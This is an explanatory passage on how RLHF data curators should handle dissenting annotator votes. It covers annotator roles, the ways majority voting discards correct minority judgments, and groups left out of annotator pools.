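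The higher error may have two causes. People with unusual but stable views may be hard to predict because the methods learn mostly from everyone else. Careless people also disagree with others often, and no method can predict random answers. The disagreement score doesn't distinguish between these groups, but asking people to rate the same items again would help. Until someone does that, the finding shows that keeping individual votes does not guarantee equal treatment, but not how much of the difference in error is unfair.

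### When a developer may overrule dissent

Whether a dissenting vote deserves a place in training depends partly on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three:

- Annotators can extend the developer's own judgment. Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning their model to the preferences of the researchers, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A developer can freely overrule these annotators.
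- Annotators can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. A majority vote may be suitable for a fact, but the curator should keep the vote shares when the aim is to measure opinion.
- Annotators can have authority because they represent the public, much like a small legislature. Developers should then follow the annotators' decisions even when they disagree with them.

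Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, while whether it is offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music depends on community standards. A developer may choose the assistant's tone. The winner of the 2020 US election is a fact, but deciding whether the assistant should name the winner or decline to answer requires representative input.

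On this account, people who like short answers have little claim against a developer who prefers long ones, because length is a matter of style. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, by contrast, treats a poor fit with a user's style as a failure worth fixing. The minority's claim is stronger on questions that call for public authority. Even there, a majority vote can be fair if those who lose one vote have a chance to win others, though this defense is weak if the same 20% lose every time.

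Dissent can matter on factual questions too. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) give the example of an evaluator who spots a privacy risk because she knows about other datasets that someone could combine with the AI's output. Nobody else sees the risk, so a majority vote removes the one correct answer.

In the medical study by Cecil and Freedman, a single first-pass annotator found only 21% of the errors. If five such annotators worked independently, at least one would notice a given error 69% of the time, but a majority would notice it only 6.6% of the time. A majority vote would therefore usually discard the judgment of those who noticed the error. Majority voting improves accuracy only when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong.

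Fazelpour and Fleisher think some minority positions do not deserve to be preserved. They recommend asking annotators for their reasons and giving less weight to judgments that lack evidence or rest on a fallacy. They also warn against treating demographic identity as expertise. Someone may recognize a subtle slur through experience and discussion within a community, but not every member of that community will have this knowledge.

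A developer may also reject a sincere and consistent judgment. Song and colleagues found training pairs in which an annotator had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Even if 20% of annotators reliably made that choice, a developer could reasonably decline to train on it, because the harm would fall on other people. Coyne accepts that annotators' authority has limits and that their view of harm must be reasonable. But the developer should record the rejection as its own decision and not describe the votes as label noise. Coyne warns that some developers could advertise independent human judgment while quietly overruling it, which would make the annotators seem responsible for the result.

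The remaining dispute is mostly about what to assume when nobody knows why a person dissented. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation, criticizes methods that treat people as noisy sensors whose errors need cleaning, and favors presuming that disagreement is meaningful. The loss corrections in *CleanRM* and FA-DPO assume the opposite. Neither assumption is safe for a whole dataset, since the DICES ratings contained both misread instructions and real differences between groups. It makes more sense to set the default by type of item. A curator can presume that dissent about an arithmetic answer is an error until someone gives a reason for it, and that dissent about tone or offense is a real preference until a repeat test suggests otherwise.

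### People who were never asked

All these policies depend on who was in the annotator pool. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the public but only 5% of annotators. Soft labels would record its view at 5%, and with five annotators per item, its view would win the majority label 0.1% of the time. A curator who knows which annotators belong to the group can give their votes more weight, but this works only if the pool includes members of the group and they are typical of it.

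A small pool of annotators can easily miss small groups. Even if Ouyang and colleagues had drawn their 40 or so contractors at random from the public, a group making up 1% of the population would have had a 67% chance of being absent. PRISM recruited more widely, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026). But PluriHarms covers only the United States, and Ali and colleagues say that conservatives, gender minorities and older adults were underrepresented in their sample.

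Munir and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed focused on wealthier countries. They also report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most annotation tools require a desktop computer. After collecting the data, researchers sometimes drop demographic categories with few people in them.

Even people who take part may not give their own opinion, so a dataset can include their votes without recording their judgments. Munir and colleagues report that some workers in poorer countries guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay.
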